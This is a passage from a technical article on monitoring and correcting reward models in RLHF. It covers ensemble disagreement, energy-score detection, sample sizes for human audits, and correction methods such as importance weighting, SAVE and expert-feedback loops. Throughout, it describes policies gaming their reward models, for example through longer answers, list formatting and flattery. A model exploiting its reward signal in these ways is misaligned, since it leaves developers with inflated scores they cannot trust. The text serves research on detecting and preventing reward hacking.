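Engineers can use KL divergence to decide when to check the reward model, for instance after every additional 10 nats. The usual estimate, the average log probability ratio, is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead averages half the squared log ratio, which is never negative but works well only when the two policies are close. If every sampled answer has a log ratio of 10, the true divergence is 10 nats and this estimate is 50. Engineers therefore need to know how another system's developers calculated KL before reusing their limit.

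A more basic problem is that KL divergence measures the policy's distance from π₀, whereas the reward model's accuracy depends on how close the policy's answers are to the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this data often differs from π₀'s answers, because it usually consists of comparisons between answers from other models. A policy can therefore be far from the reward model's training data even when its KL divergence from π₀ is zero.

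Out-of-distribution detection looks for answers unlike the training data. LeVine and colleagues, who tested a reward model on translated text, adapted a method from classification called the energy score. For a pair of answers, it is

S = −log(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)).

Classifiers tend to produce larger outputs for inputs that resemble their training examples, so a high S suggests unfamiliar text. The method needs only the reward model's scores.

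The energy score worked poorly on single pairs. A randomly chosen pair with translated answers had a more suspicious score than an English pair 72.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Under the field's usual definition of the false-positive rate, a threshold that accepted 95% of English pairs also accepted about 71% of pairs with translated answers. The score is more useful for whole batches. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, 72.8% corresponds to a shift of about 0.86 standard deviations. The average over 100 pairs would then shift by 8.6 standard errors, which is easy to detect.

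Detection also improved as the shift grew. This is a drawback for training, because the reward model was most overconfident when only a small share of the words had changed, and small shifts were harder to detect.

Another weakness of the formula is that optimization in RLHF raises scores, which lowers S and can make overrated answers look more familiar than ordinary ones. If both answers' scores rise from 1 to 6, for example, S falls from −1.7 to −6.7. Adding a constant to every score also changes S, without changing the reward model's predictions. LeVine and colleagues tested the formula on translated and scrambled text, not on answers from a policy trained to score highly. Developers who have the reward model's training data could instead compare its internal representations of new answers with those of training answers, which avoids using the score to measure familiarity.

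### Disagreement among reward models

Engineers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where their scores differ. The models should agree on answers like those in the data. On unfamiliar answers, random differences in their training may lead to different scores. For k models with average score r̄, the usual measure is the variance,

(1/k) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)².

This requires a common zero point, which scores learned from comparisons lack. Eisenstein and colleagues created one by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

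*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on identical data with different random seeds. As a policy trained on the models' average score, the variance among their scores almost tripled. When a quarter of the labels were deliberately reversed, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. No single threshold would suit both cases, so engineers should compare the variance with its value at the start of the run.

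Subtracting a multiple of the variance across the reward models from the reward kept the increase to about 20% with the noisy labels. Without a KL penalty, this method reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A policy trained to avoid disagreement among the reward models can still exploit errors they share, so low variance is weaker evidence of reliability once variance is part of the reward.

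How engineers build the ensemble also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. During RLHF on summaries, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models with different pretraining disagreed the most. When two of them picked the best of 16 answers to the same prompt, they chose different answers more than half the time.

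Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed underestimates the uncertainty. Bai and colleagues' early test likewise compared reward models that began from the same pretraining data, though they were trained on separate halves of the data used in the test. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap between these models' scores may therefore have understated the problem.

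### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining did not prevent the rise in lists. Three of the five members, and the ensemble's average, led to policies that used lists in about half of their answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

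In the earlier length example, suppose five straight-line reward models each learn from their own 1,000 ratings of answers between 50 and 150 words, and each rating has a random error of 10 points. Their slopes will all be close to 0.5 points per word, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. When answers grow from 100 to 300 words, the models predict gains of about 100 points and differ by only about 2 points, although the true gain is zero. Adding more models would reduce the uncertainty around the estimate of 100 but would not move it toward zero.

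Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each reward model's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every model and uⱼ is independent for each. With J models,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. Consider two ensembles of five models:

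| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ensemble B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4.05 |

Ensemble B has a quarter of the disagreement but 20 times the error variance, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every reward model shares. Suppose an answer's true quality is 3 and every reward model gives it a 5. The scores would be the same if its true quality were 5 and the models made no error. Afrin and Shihab prove that engineers need outside information about quality, or additional assumptions, to distinguish the two cases.

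Evaluator models from different developers are not necessarily independent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on math problems, using the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was less independent than the four family names suggest.

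A stronger AI judge can provide some outside information if it was trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did.

If engineers treat one judge as the truth, its random errors look like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two judges with independent errors. Engineers calculate the reward models' errors relative to each judge, then measure how the two sets of errors vary together. Each judge's random errors appear in only one set, so they cancel on average. The method is most credible when the judges are very different, such as an exact checker and a language model, because two similar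 language models may make the same mistakes.

### Fresh judgments of current answers

To test the reward model's accuracy directly, engineers sample prompts at random, draw two answers to each from the current policy, and ask people which is better. Raters should not see the reward model's scores.

A fixed benchmark cannot replace this test. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models scored almost the same on held-out data from their training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet once optimization began, they often gave their highest scores to different answers, and policies trained on one of them did not necessarily score well on the others. The benchmark did not contain the answers on which they differed. Even a regularly updated benchmark will miss drift if its answers come from other policies.

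The same human judgments can test calibration, but small samples exaggerate the error. With 610 comparisons split by confidence into ten groups of 61, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show an average error of about 4 percentage points.

A low calibration error is also not enough, since a model that cannot tell good answers from bad ones can still be perfectly calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The score is lower when predictions are both calibrated and informative.

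Engineers can also track the gap between reward and answer quality over time. If the reward is a probability of correctness, they subtract the share of correct answers from the average reward. If the reward model learned its scores from comparisons, they can use the earlier test of new answers against old ones. They take the share of comparisons in which the reward model predicts people will prefer the new answer, and subtract the share in which people actually do. A growing gap means that scores are rising faster than the answers are improving.

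### Checking every answer during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor could make these checks at every step because they used math problems with answer keys. Their judge has 26 billion parameters. It reads a problem and an answer, then gives probabilities to the options "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. The system asks with the options in both orders, averages the probability of "correct" to get p, and calculates the reward as

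r = σ(1.036 · log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

The two constants came from the 1,024 labeled answers mentioned earlier and stayed fixed during training. For example, a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

At each of 100 training steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600. Software compared every answer with the key and logged the result, but the policy trained only on the judge's reward. The logs allowed the researchers to measure several things separately:

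| Measure on the policy's answers | Calibrated judge | Next-token judge |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average reward minus share correct | −4 to −6 points | −9 to −13 points |

The next-token judge used the same language model, the same adjustment for option order, and the same calibration procedure. The calibrated judge scored the answers slightly too low throughout.

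The 95.6% figure overstates how well the judge ranked answers in training. It comes from comparing answers across different problems, so a correct answer to an easy problem may be compared with a wrong answer to a hard one. GRPO compares only answers to the same problem. In groups where one of the eight answers was correct, the calibrated judge ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the next-token judge and 12.5% for guessing. An on-policy audit should therefore compare answers to the same prompt, as training does.

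The run on hard problems shows why one measure is not enough. The judge was overconfident, but a correct answer still outscored a wrong one 89% of the time, so a test of ranking alone would have missed most of the overconfidence. The share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout the run, which suggests that the harder problems caused the overconfidence rather than the change in the policy.

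This experiment tested one small, 1.7-billion-parameter policy, with one run per reward. The researchers' company, FuturixAI, built the judge. Their check is also hard to repeat where no answer key exists. At 1,000 human judgments a day, labeling 25,600 answers would take almost 26 days, so developers who rely on human judgment have to check a sample.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose the reward model's accuracy was 75% at the start of a round, and engineers want to know whether it has fallen to 70%. They choose a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The required number of independent comparisons is approximately

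n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. With p₀ = 0.75 and p₁ = 0.70, n is about 610. At 1,000 judgments a day, that is less than a day's work.

This assumes that engineers know the old accuracy exactly. If they estimate it from a sample of the same size, they need about 1,250 comparisons in each sample. The number also rises steeply for smaller falls:

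| Fall in accuracy | Old accuracy known | Old accuracy estimated (per sample) | Ten subgroups, old accuracies known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 160 | 330 | 1,600 |
| 75% to 70% | 610 | 1,250 | 6,100 |
| 75% to 72% | 1,670 | 3,400 | 16,700 |
| 75% to 74% | 14,830 | 29,820 | 148,300 |

Checking ten subgroups, such as code, medical questions and creative writing, takes ten times as many comparisons if each needs the same precision. It also raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% with one test to 40% with ten independent tests. Reducing each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5% keeps the total near 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed per subgroup from 610 to about 1,030.

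Subgroups are still worth checking because an average can hide a severe failure in one of them. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 55% on medical questions, which make up 5% of prompts, and stays the same elsewhere. Overall accuracy falls by only 1 point, so detecting the failure reliably would take about 14,830 comparisons from a random sample of all prompts, but only about 40 from medical questions alone.

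Agnihotri and Kapoor found large differences of this kind in a separate test. When their judge's raw probability was above 90%, it was correct 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but only 74% of the time on programming problems.

Comparisons that share a prompt are not fully independent, so each adds less information, and engineers need more of them than the table lists. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same prompt, they need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many, or about 980 instead of 610. Using a new prompt for each pair avoids this increase.

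In iterated RLHF, developers can run the audit without collecting extra labels. They can test the existing reward model on a random part of each new batch of comparisons before adding that part to the training data. If they choose pairs on which reward models disagree, as Asghari and colleagues did, those pairs will be unusually difficult, and accuracy on them will not reflect overall accuracy. Developers should therefore still choose part of each batch at random.

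### A monitoring routine

A practical routine could combine these checks as follows:

1. During training, software records scores, answer length, common formats, KL divergence and disagreement among reward models. Engineers compare each with its value at the start of the round.
2. If a signal changes sharply, they pause optimization, read a sample of answers, and order an early human audit.
3. At the end of every round, people judge at least 610 random pairs from the current policy, plus extra pairs from important subgroups. Engineers measure the reward model's accuracy and calibration on them before using them for training.
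4. Raters also judge some new answers against old ones, which shows whether the answers have improved as much as the scores predict.
5. Raters judge a set of old pairs again. If their verdicts change by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, the target itself may have changed.

The human audit should go ahead even when the automatic signals look normal, because an error they share may leave all of them unchanged. A developer who audits 26 rounds a year at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a year even if accuracy never falls. The developer can confirm a result with a second sample before changing the reward model.

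Researchers have tested several parts of this routine. Disagreement rose during optimization in both ensemble studies, but both kept their reward models fixed and used models that are small by current standards. LeVine and colleagues' detector has been useful only as a baseline on artificial shifts. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* tested reward models on later batches of human comparisons in production, and Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout a short run in mathematics. None of these studies tested the whole routine, so it is still unclear how often the automatic signals would prompt an audit before the policy got worse.

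## How a drifting reward model is corrected

When an audit shows that a reward model has drifted, engineers need labels that apply to the policy's current answers. Several methods avoid the cost of new human judgments by reusing the old comparisons or having the models label new answers.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

A pair of answers that the current policy might still write tells engineers more than a pair it would never write now. Ackermann and colleagues use this fact in a method called off-policy corrected reward modeling. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, but multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight,

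w = [π(y₊ | x) · π(y₋ | x)] / [π₀(y₊ | x) · π₀(y₋ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the answers. If both answers are now twice as probable as before, the pair's weight is 4. If both are half as probable, it is 0.25.

The weighted loss averaged over π₀'s answers equals the ordinary loss averaged over π's answers. As the number of old comparisons grows, the reward model therefore approaches θ*, the best compromise for the current answers, instead of θ°, the best compromise for the old ones. This removes the inconsistency described earlier without new answers or labels.

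The full ratio would also include the probability that people prefer y₊ to y₋, which cancels only if people would judge the pair today as they did before. Importance weighting can therefore correct for covariate shift but not for target change.

In the earlier length example, a straight-line reward model learned from answers of 50 to 150 words to add 0.5 points per word. Suppose the policy now writes 100 to 200 words, where the best slope is 0.25. The weights remove the old answers below 100 words, and a line fitted to the rest has a slope of 0.375, halfway to the right value. More old data cannot correct the remaining error, because it contains no answers longer than 150 words. A language model's old data may likewise contain almost no answers like those the current policy writes.

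In theory, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update. That would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it at intervals:

1. Fit the first reward model to π₀'s comparisons in the ordinary way.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples.
3. Compute how probable each old answer is under the latest policy, and retrain the reward model with the resulting weights.
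4. Continue from the latest policy, using it as the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the network that estimates PPO's baseline, then return to step 2.

Shorter intervals between resets should keep the reward model closer to the policy, but they gave worse final results in tests by Ackermann and colleagues. The researchers suspect that frequent resets disrupt training because the baseline network is inaccurate just after each one.

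### When a few pairs carry most of the weight

Uneven weights waste data. Suppose five pairs have weights of 4, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Statisticians measure the information left in such a sample by its effective size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 6² / 17.375 = 2.1.

The five comparisons are worth only about two, because the first dominates the result.

The loss is much greater when the policy moves far. The effective sample size is roughly the number of comparisons divided by C⁴, where C is the coverage coefficient defined earlier. Each answer in the pair contributes a factor of C². If the current policy matches best-of-16 sampling from π₀, C⁴ is 68, so 100,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of about 1,500. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, C⁴ is at least e²⁰, or 485 million, and almost no dataset would be large enough. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion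 to the largest weight.

A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the five weights become 2, 1, 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective sample rises to 3.7. This adds some bias, because the weighted sample no longer exactly matches the current policy's answers. With η = 0, all the weights equal 1, which is ordinary training.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power η = 0.001. They describe this as roughly a geometric mean of the tokens' probability ratios, although an exact mean for their 106-token chat answers would use a power of about 0.009. They also capped the raw weights at 10 by mixing some of the current policy into the denominator. The final weights were therefore nearly equal. Since 10^0.001 is about 1.002, no pair's loss could rise by more than about 0.2%, and to halve a pair's loss,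 the policy would have to make the pair around e⁶⁹³ times less probable.

### Results on summaries and chat

The method improved the policy in every setting tested. The measure was how often the policy's answer scored higher than a reference answer from the dataset, according to a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | One reweighting | Two reweightings |
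|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large on summaries and small on chat. Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. In one longer run on summaries, a third reweighting raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fourth raised it only to 74.9%. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold reward model as the judge. Two reweightings added only 19% to the total running time, because generating answers for PPO takes far longer than retraining the reward model.

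The weights' role in these gains is less clear. In a separate comparison, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method with two reweightings won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference to the latest policy while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not require a new reward model. The rest might come from the weights, or from replacing one reward model with another that makes slightly different mistakes. Retraining with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the tests did not include it. Varying η from 0.001 to 0.03 produced win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, which also suggests that the strength of the weights mattered little.

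Older research on neural networks gives another reason for doubt. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small study of image classifiers, reported the same result.

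*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang et al., 2021) traces the fading effect of importance weights to losses such as cross-entropy, which reward models also use. When the model already scores the preferred response well above the other, the gradient is approximately w · e^(−gap), where w is the pair's weight and the gap is the difference in scores. A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by log 4, or about 1.4 points, which becomes negligible if training keeps widening every gap. In the paper, losses that shrink more slowly as the gap grows restore the effect of the weights. Stopping early also helps, so a reward model that sees its data only once or twice may be less affected.

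The method also requires π₀'s probability for every old answer, which engineers may not have if the comparisons include answers from other companies' models.

### Treating the newer answer as the better one

Reweighting cannot supply judgments of answers that no one has compared. Other methods sample new answers from the current policy and replace the human label with an assumption about which answer is better. A poor assumption can make training worse. Ackermann and colleagues tested, for comparison, a method in which software groups ten answers by meaning and labels an answer from the largest group as preferred. Its win rate on summaries was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, although the results varied widely between seeds.

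*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* assumes instead that training has improved the policy. Its algorithm alternates between the two models:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy, and use the reward model to choose a good and a bad one.
2. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps.
3. Keep the checkpoint whose answers most often outscore the previous policy's. If it wins less than 60% of the time, stop.
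4. On a separate set of prompts, sample one answer from the old policy and one from the new policy. Label the new answer as preferred.
5. Discard a pair if the reward model scores the new answer lower by more than one standard deviation. Retrain the reward model on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs from the first round that the original reward model labeled.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model on two chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, so updating the reward model appears to account for about 7 points of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 38.4%, compared with 34.7% for DPO. The Arena-Hard figure is not corrected for length, and the answers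 were 19% longer.

The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while accuracy on chat and safety barely changed. A different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original.

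A reward model can learn from a policy it trained, possibly because the policy has its own knowledge from pretraining and applies the reward model's preferences to new prompts more sensibly than the reward model does. Consistent with this, training the reward model only on labels from its original version lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points.

But the labels are noisy. In one test, the chosen checkpoints won 58% to 67% of comparisons by the reward model's own scores, so even if those scores were perfect, at least a third of the unfiltered labels would be wrong. Random errors of this size weaken the signal but don't reverse it.

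When overoptimization makes newer answers worse than older ones, the algorithm labels the wrong answers as better. Suppose a reward model whose score rises linearly with length has pushed the policy from 200-word answers to 300-word answers, and quality has fallen from 100 to 75. The algorithm still labels the 300-word answers as better, so the reward model is trained again to prefer longer answers. The checkpoint test and the filter don't catch the mistake because both rely on the same reward model, which scores every 300-word answer above the 200-word ones.

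The 60% rule caught one decline. In a run that divided the prompts into four smaller rounds, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.7% to 44.9% over three rounds and then fell to 40.3%. The win rate measured by the reward model also fell in the fourth round, to 57.7%, which triggered the rule. A decline that appears in both measures is easier to catch than one in which the reward model's scores keep rising while quality falls.

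### Treating above-average scores as labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, make a different assumption: that the reward model can already tell a prompt's clearly good answers from its clearly bad ones. Their method, SAVE, adds a small output to the reward model that predicts the average score V(x) of the policy's answers from the prompt alone. At each training step,

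1. the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. the system subtracts V(x) from each score and removes answers too close to zero.
3. the reward model trains to raise the scores of answers above V(x) and lower those of answers below it. If all the remaining answers to a prompt are on the same side, the system skips that prompt.
4. V(x) moves toward the new average score, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

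At first, an answer counts only if it scores at least 1.1 points above or below V(x). This threshold falls to zero halfway through training, so the reward model starts with easy cases and later also trains on ambiguous ones.

The learned average keeps the reward model from learning some false preferences. In one example, two correct answers to a question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719. A simpler method that prefers the highest-scoring answer and rejects the lowest-scoring one would train the reward model to treat the second as better. SAVE predicted an average of 5.375 for this prompt, and both scores were above it, so it counted both answers as good.

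Wang and colleagues started from a strong reward model with 3 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on six public benchmarks. The average over the six was:

| Training | With Qwen2.5-3B as policy | With Qwen3-4B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on old comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest score against lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
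| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

SAVE's improvement is small but larger than the gain from further training on old comparisons. SAVE also worked better when the policy kept changing, which suggests that fresh answers were useful. Training took 29 hours instead of 26. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original.

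*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal representations into the reward model, so that scores can respond to changes in the policy. In Wang and colleagues' comparison using the larger policy, this method reached 52.0% on the same measure, against 53.3% for SAVE when the reward model and policy trained together.

These results are weak evidence about drift, because the six benchmarks use fixed answers rather than ones generated by the current policy. The benchmarks also test ranking rather than calibration, so they would not detect overconfidence in the reward model, which could result from a method that pushes scores apart without new evidence.

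SAVE would leave a consistent bias in place. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, most of them will score above the average for their prompts, and SAVE will raise their scores further. Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that policy training naturally exposes the reward model's weaknesses, which SAVE can then correct. But their argument assumes that the loss rises when the reward model's true errors do. Since the labels come from the reward model, a confident error may not raise the loss at all.

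### Collecting new expert feedback

Outside judgments avoid this circularity. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses them sparingly when training a policy to write critiques. Each training iteration first updates a reward model for critiques on one part of the data, so that it suits the critiques the policy now writes. The updated reward model then scores the critiques for the rest of the data.

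In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study how much expert judgment such updates need and what form it should take. They train the policy until it overoptimizes the reward model, collect an expert's feedback on the policy's latest answers, update the reward model, and resume training.

They used two tasks with no single correct answer:

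- Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, played the expert.
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert.

The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored the answer from 0 to 100. The reward model started as a copy of the untrained policy, prompted to grade answers in the same way. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty in the story-writing task, so only the quality of the grading limited overoptimization.

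To find the best achievable result, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, but required on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. They then measured the share of this gain achieved by each method that used fewer expert judgments, and called this share the performance gap recovered.

Training on grades from a fixed reward model recovered 8% of the gap for Qwen and 39% for Haiku. For both, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton found the decline hard to reverse, so in the prompt-based versions of the loop they paused every 50 steps and asked the expert to grade 100 answers. If the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation, they updated the reward model.

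### Prompts, written judgments and scores

The update that takes the fewest resources changes the reward model's grading instructions and leaves its weights alone. The expert model received ten answers, along with its own judgments and the reward model's, and wrote a rubric for grading more like the expert. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics for Qwen and 10 for Haiku, tested them on 800 to 960 expert-graded answers, and averaged the grades from the best three. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing rubrics and checking for overoptimization rather than writing the rubrics.

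For Qwen, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all the improvement came by the end of the first of four updates. For Haiku, rubrics also recovered about 35%, no better than the original grading prompt. Showing the reward model complete examples of the expert's grading worked worse, except when each story prompt had its own examples. That version recovered about 35% for Qwen with 5,000 judgments but brought no improvement for Haiku.

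Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's complete written judgments worked much better. The model learned to write the critique, reason about the score and then give the number. Because reward models trained this way withstood more optimization, Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a decline.

| Update | Qwen3-8B, gap recovered | Qwen3-8B, expert judgments | Haiku 4.5, gap recovered | Haiku 4.5, expert judgments |
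|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric prompts | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Full judgments, small batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Full judgments, large batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Batches twice as large |
| Scores only | Overoptimized within 200 steps of each update | Same as large batches | Not tested | – |

The numbers of judgments are relative to those for direct training. For Qwen, the smallest batches were 3,000 judgments at the start and 1,500 at each update, and the largest were 20,000 and 10,000. Fine-tuning on too few examples at first lowered the reward model's agreement with the expert, so a developer cannot begin with a few hundred judgments.

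The last row shows how much the written feedback mattered. Ye and Benton gave one reward model as many judgments as the best version received, but included only the scores, without the written critiques. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, yet the policy overoptimized it again almost immediately. When the expert writes that a story's ending contradicts its opening, instead of only scoring it 62, the reward model gets a reason for the mediocre score that may apply to many stories the expert has not read.

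However, the comparison does not isolate the value of the critique, because the scores-only reward model predicted a number directly, while the others generated written reasoning first. That reasoning may have made them harder to exploit, regardless of the expert's feedback.

Experts may not need to give scores. In another version, the reward model read the expert's critique and wrote its own grading of the story. Ye and Benton then removed any gradings that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the reward model on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on a similar amount of data with full judgments. It worked equally well without the expert's scores, which suits human experts who can explain a story's faults more reliably than they can rate it out of 100.

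Ye and Benton also tested whether the age of the answers mattered. They used reward models from successive rounds to train new policies from the beginning, one policy per reward model. The first reward model, trained only on the starting policy's answers, did not recover the whole gap, but the second and third did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's answers, but the later two agreed more on answers given after several hundred training steps. The later models had also been trained on more judgments, so fresher answers may not explain the entire difference.

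Ye and Benton found that choosing answers that were difficult for the reward model gave no advantage over choosing at random. In Google DeepMind's continuous updating, by contrast, choosing informative comparisons greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Ye and Benton only tested choosing examples for a prompt, which can hold just five to ten, so their result does not rule out a benefit for fine-tuning.

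### Tracking agreement with the expert

Throughout training, Ye and Benton measured how closely the reward model's preferences matched the expert's. For each prompt, they calculated the answers' advantages over the average score, once from the expert's scores (A_E) and once from the reward model's (A_P). They then averaged the correlation between the two over all prompts:

ρ = average over prompts of E[A_E · A_P] / (σ_E · σ_P),

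where σ_E and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two sets.

The measure follows from how training works. In one small step of size ε, an answer's probability changes by approximately ε · π(y | x) · A_P. Summing the effect over all answers gives

change in expert score ≈ ε · E[A_E · A_P].

If the reward model's scores correlate positively with the expert's on every prompt, a small training step should raise the expert's score. Suppose the reward model gives four answers 80, 70, 60 and 50 points, and the expert gives them 70, 60, 65 and 45. The correlation is 0.84, and training on the reward model's scores improves the answers. If the expert's scores were 55, 65, 60 and 60, the correlation would be −0.32, and the same training would make the answers worse.

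The correlation fell as optimization continued, and fell faster for reward models that the policy could exploit more easily. After 350 steps, Ye and Benton collected new feedback from the expert and wrote new prompts for Qwen's reward model. The new prompts generally did not restore the correlation to its level at the start of training. By then the reward model was giving nearly every story close to the highest score, so it could hardly tell them apart. Ye and Benton conclude that a reward model's judgment is harder to adjust through prompts once a policy has optimized against it.

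Part of the fall in correlation may come from random error in the expert's scores. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points from one grading to the next. If the quality of a prompt's stories has a standard deviation of 10 points and the expert's random error is 4.5, even a perfect reward model would reach a correlation of only 0.91. If the stories become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 5 points, the limit drops to 0.74. Random error cannot explain the whole fall, because fine-tuning Qwen's reward model on new judgments raised the correlation sharply.

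A high correlation also does not guarantee progress. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. The predicted change for a single step was usually too optimistic, and was often an increase when the score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest this is because a few serious failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, can lower the score much faster than ordinary training raises it. For Haiku, by contrast, fine-tuning often failed to raise the correlation noticeably, yet the policy recovered the whole gap.

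The measure is most useful before training, for comparing similar reward models, such as two rubrics written in the same way. Estimating it accurately takes around 1,000 expert judgments, more than the 610 comparisons in the earlier audit.

The main limitation is that a language model played the expert. Opus applied the same instructions throughout and produced thousands of critiques on demand, without the fatigue a human expert would face. The ratios for Qwen imply that the version that recovered 80% of the gap used about 7,500 critiques. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read a story and write a critique, that would take almost 1,900 hours, close to a full working year. Opus and Haiku also came from the same company and may share preferences that a human expert does not. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, on two tasks.

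### Matching the correction to the drift

The methods differ mainly in where they get information about the new answers, which determines the errors they can correct.

| Method | What it needs | Drift it can repair | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Old comparisons, and π₀'s probability for each answer | Covariate shift within the range of the old answers | The policy has moved too far, or people's standards have changed |
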